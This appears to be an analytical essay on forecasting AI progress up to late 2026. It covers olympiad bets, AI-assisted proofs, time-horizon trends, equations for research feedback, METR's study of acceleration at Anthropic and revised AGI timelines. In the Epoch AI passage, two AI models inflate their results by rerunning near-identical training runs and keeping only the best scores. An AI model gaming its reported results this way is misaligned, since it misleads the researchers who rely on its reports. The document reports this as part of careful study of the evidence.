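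Todd suggested that the result could have been a fluke, or that Anthropic could have been catching up with rivals on some tests. The company might also have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use. Todd thought these explanations more likely than a lasting acceleration from better general skills or from AI's help with research. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro matched the estimated ECI score within weeks, which fits a continuing trend across the industry. But an acceleration at Anthropic is more plausible now than in the spring, because METR estimated in a November study of the company that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

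A model can be close to the trend on a broad index and still have a sudden effect in one field. According to Epoch AI, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Some of that rise reflects greater effort as well as the model's ability, since Anthropic had given partners early access to search for flaws.

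### The olympiad forecasts

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made one of the few forecasts that put numbers on their disagreement about takeoff. In late 2021, they discussed whether an AI system could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%.

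In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had considered them equally reliable, and who took their forecasts as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If AI had failed, they should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84.

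The result is even weaker evidence about whether progress is smooth, because the forecast was about a date. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points at the 2024 olympiad, one short of gold, although they took days over some of the problems. AI therefore approached the gold standard in visible steps, which fits Christiano's general view, but it did so sooner than he expected.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

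The next year, AI solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the community behind the proof-checking language Lean, certified the proof the next day. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

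Few experts had expected this so soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast was that AI would not have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for more than twenty years. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, three years after the survey.

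This was a large forecasting error, but it doesn't show that the underlying ability jumped. A conjecture is either proved or not, so the record changes all at once even if the ability behind it improves smoothly. No value of the ECI or of METR's horizon corresponded to proving the Riemann hypothesis. METR published its estimate of about a working week on the same day as Alpöge's proof, and the two results are compatible. The horizon describes typical success on a set of software tasks, while a mathematician needs only one success on a problem and can discard failed attempts if a computer checks the answers.

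Two companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. The timing is some evidence that several developers reached a threshold at about the same time, because it would be a strange coincidence if either company had depended on a secret that its rival lacked. But we can't tell from these successes alone how many other problems the companies tried, how much computing power they used, or how much of the work their mathematicians did. A forecaster would need those figures for a series of models to say whether the proofs were ahead of a trend.

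### Extending the line from 2023

The table compares a hypothetical forecast with METR's later measurements and the November 2026 figure. The forecast starts from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and assumes that the horizon would keep doubling every 196 days. It is hypothetical because METR had not yet invented the metric.

| Date | Model | Line from GPT-4 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
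| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 minutes | 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| November 2026 | Best models | 7 hours | about 40 hours |

The forecaster would have seemed too optimistic in 2024, about right in early 2025 and far too cautious by late 2026. They would have correctly predicted that progress would continue after GPT-4's long lead, and that AI would go from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours. But their trend line was too low by a factor of about six at the end, equivalent to 16 months of progress at the assumed rate.

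The error is larger on the ECI. If the index had kept rising at its rate before reasoning models, it would have been at 144 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162. The earlier trend would not have reached 162 until the spring of 2029.

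## Whether AI that does AI research will bend the curve

AI progress has run ahead of its older trend since 2024, and AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If this research feedback is strong, the pace of progress depends on the level that AI has already reached. Forecasters often describe it with a short differential equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the capability of the best AI system and dA/dt is its growth rate. The constant k sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly the growth rate depends on A. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

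The table starts with A = 1 and k = 1 per year.

| Years | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 4 | 12 |
| r = 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 148 |
| r = 2 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | infinite | – | – |

For r = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which is hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and all the doublings together take exactly one year. Few if any forecasters expect a real quantity to become infinite. They treat the end of that year as the date by which something outside the equation must have slowed the growth.

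### Where r comes from

In a paper of August 2026, Forethought traces r to a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. If L researchers are working, then

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29%. A fixed human workforce therefore gives r = 1 − β, which is below 1. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by the growing number of people working on it.

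Now suppose AI systems do all the research as well as people can, and let A stand for their efficiency, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing power. With computing power C, the amount of research labour is L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. If C stays fixed, growth accelerates towards a finite date when λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2 and the percentage growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling of efficiency. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, so that β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling.

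This model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in how intelligent each system is. Forethought regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Growth that never reaches infinity

In the equation with A^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Forethought shows that this is a consequence of using a power of A, and gives a counterexample:

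dA/dt = A·log A

If A starts at 2, time is measured in years and the logarithm is natural, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. A could grow this way if it were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from each other's work.

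Research also proceeds in steps, as developers build a model, use it to help build the next one, and repeat. Suppose each step adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If every step takes a year, A grows enormously but remains finite after any number of years. The continuous version of this rule is the r = 2 case above, which reaches infinity after one year.

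To reach infinity by a fixed date, developers would have to complete infinitely many steps before it. The time per step, which Forethought calls the generation time, must therefore shrink towards zero, and fast enough for the total to stay finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

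2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

By contrast, if the steps take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. The first million steps take about 14 years.

Forethought doubts that generation times can get anywhere near zero. Developers can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving its initial training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. If every step in Solomonoff's example took at least three months, computers would be 32 times faster after four years, not infinitely fast. The curve would bend upwards at first, but then their speed would double every three months until it neared some other limit and levelled off.

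This rules out very little that matters for safety. Even if research feedback only made progress ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence that feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

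Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the rates as about 15 points a year before that date and 29 since. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. METR's overall estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed covers only well-specified tasks.

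The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of progress afterwards. That reading does not fit the data once the unreleased models are included.

A faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

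Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind that attribution. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rivals move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case for an acceleration is fairly good, but accepting that AI caused most of it requires trusting METR's judgment.

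METR and Anthropic also disagreed about how early the change was visible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, credits AI with part of its progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

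The remark does not quantify the effect. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, so heavy use of AI is only weak evidence that progress has sped up.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither AI system had seen it. Each system had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the results with those of the human method.

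On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and after adjusting for this, Epoch AI credited it with 15%. Sol seemed to have copied existing techniques instead of inventing one. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both systems made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores, which can make a useless method look good. For example, if scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). A human researcher using such an assistant would have to check everything it reported.

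Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the human method even though they had probably seen it in their training data. This suggests that carrying out an idea was hard, as well as coming up with one.

Epoch AI's result does not contradict METR's. At Anthropic, people can choose the ideas and give AI the parts it does well, while Epoch AI's test left everything to the AI. The test also covered only one invention and used public models, which may be weaker than those Anthropic uses internally. The result is still good evidence that the equation with r = 1 + λ − β did not yet apply to the models tested, because that equation assumes AI can completely replace researchers.

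### What bottlenecks do to r

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms, and faster research mainly helps with the algorithms. If each source normally provides half of all progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour.

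Cotra's own range at this stage is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more help to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement between these figures is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation is loose enough to be consistent with a wide range of answers.

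If computing power for experiments stays fixed, the square root that makes a doubling so demanding also weakens the feedback by halving the effective value of λ. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r falls from 1.2 to 0.9. AI would still make research faster than it would otherwise be, but each doubling of capability would take 7% longer than the last. The drop in r would be smaller if better algorithms also made experiments need less computing power, since researchers could run more of them on the same chips.

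A task that only people can do sets a firmer limit. Suppose choosing what to work on takes a tenth of all research time and still needs human judgment. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research could speed up at most tenfold. Near that limit, extra AI labour would add almost nothing, so λ would fall towards zero and r towards 1 − β, its value for a fixed human workforce. If AI then learned to make those choices well, the limit would disappear and r would rise again, perhaps abruptly.

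Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instantaneous coding would at most double their output, and they would have little reason to write eight times as much code. In the square-root model, an eightfold increase in code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive.

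However, the extra code may be wordier or less useful than the code people used to write. A reader of Kwa's analysis commented that when code is easy to produce, a team can test more product ideas but doesn't find good ones more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with the conclusion.

Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. But as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public cannot tell how closely METR could examine each one.

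### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its predicted dates several times as evidence about research feedback has come in. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

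The group's later forecasts use more precise milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Dates |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
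| Around the start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | The same median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again, and Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

Measurements in early 2026 supported the later dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and human staff to slow. By July, more data had raised the estimated pace from 65% to about 75%.

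AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that the dates had already begun to move closer in the spring. The forecasters then looked for a better way to tell when AI would automate coding. They had been extending the trend in METR's time horizon, but nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The forecasters preferred the method based on programmer speedup, and the new dates were only slightly earlier.

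The largest change came in November, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% increase in pace, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

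Their new forecasts assume that no company or government deliberately slows AI development by much, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at nearly all tasks before 2028. Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date was February 2027.

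Several of these methods start from the same Anthropic figures, so they provide less independent support than their number suggests. The February date is especially doubtful because the forecasters based it on a few runs of a model that had just failed an important test, and they did not yet know why. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. Still, their conclusion that progress will be faster than they thought in August does not depend on that model.

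### Why the past trend cannot settle the question

A small difference in r has little effect at first. The table again starts with A = 1 and k = 1 per year.

| r | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |

After a year, the highest value is about 11% above the lowest. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so measurements of AI are far too rough to tell these curves apart in time. Forethought adds that even a perfect measurement over a limited range could not tell them apart, because accelerating growth can slow before it reaches infinity and slowing growth can speed up again.

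Early readings of the feedback itself have the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues used speed-ups from AI of 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. If the speed-up grows by another 0.5 every six months, progress will be 2.7 times as fast as the old rate by November 2027. If the excess over 1 instead keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, as it did when it rose from 0.2 to 0.7, progress will be almost ten times as fast.

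More history would not solve this problem, because people did nearly all the research behind the older data. Those data show how quickly a growing human workforce with growing computing power improved AI. They show almost nothing about how much an extra AI researcher contributes or which tasks will still need people. The error margins that Farmer and Lafond measured for past technologies do not account for AI taking over research either, since few of those technologies helped to do the research that improved them.

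Extending the old trend could also overestimate progress. That trend depended on rapid growth in computing power and staff, and if that growth slows, AI's contribution may only make up for the slowdown. The next two years of data would then follow a straight line despite two large changes, because they cancelled out.

Forecasters can learn more by measuring the development process directly. Forethought suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company's models improved twice as much per generation as before. If each generation still took six months, progress would be twice as fast, but if each took only three months, progress would be four times as fast. An annual capability score would show the faster progress in both cases, but not how much of it came from shorter generations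 or how much further the company could shorten them.
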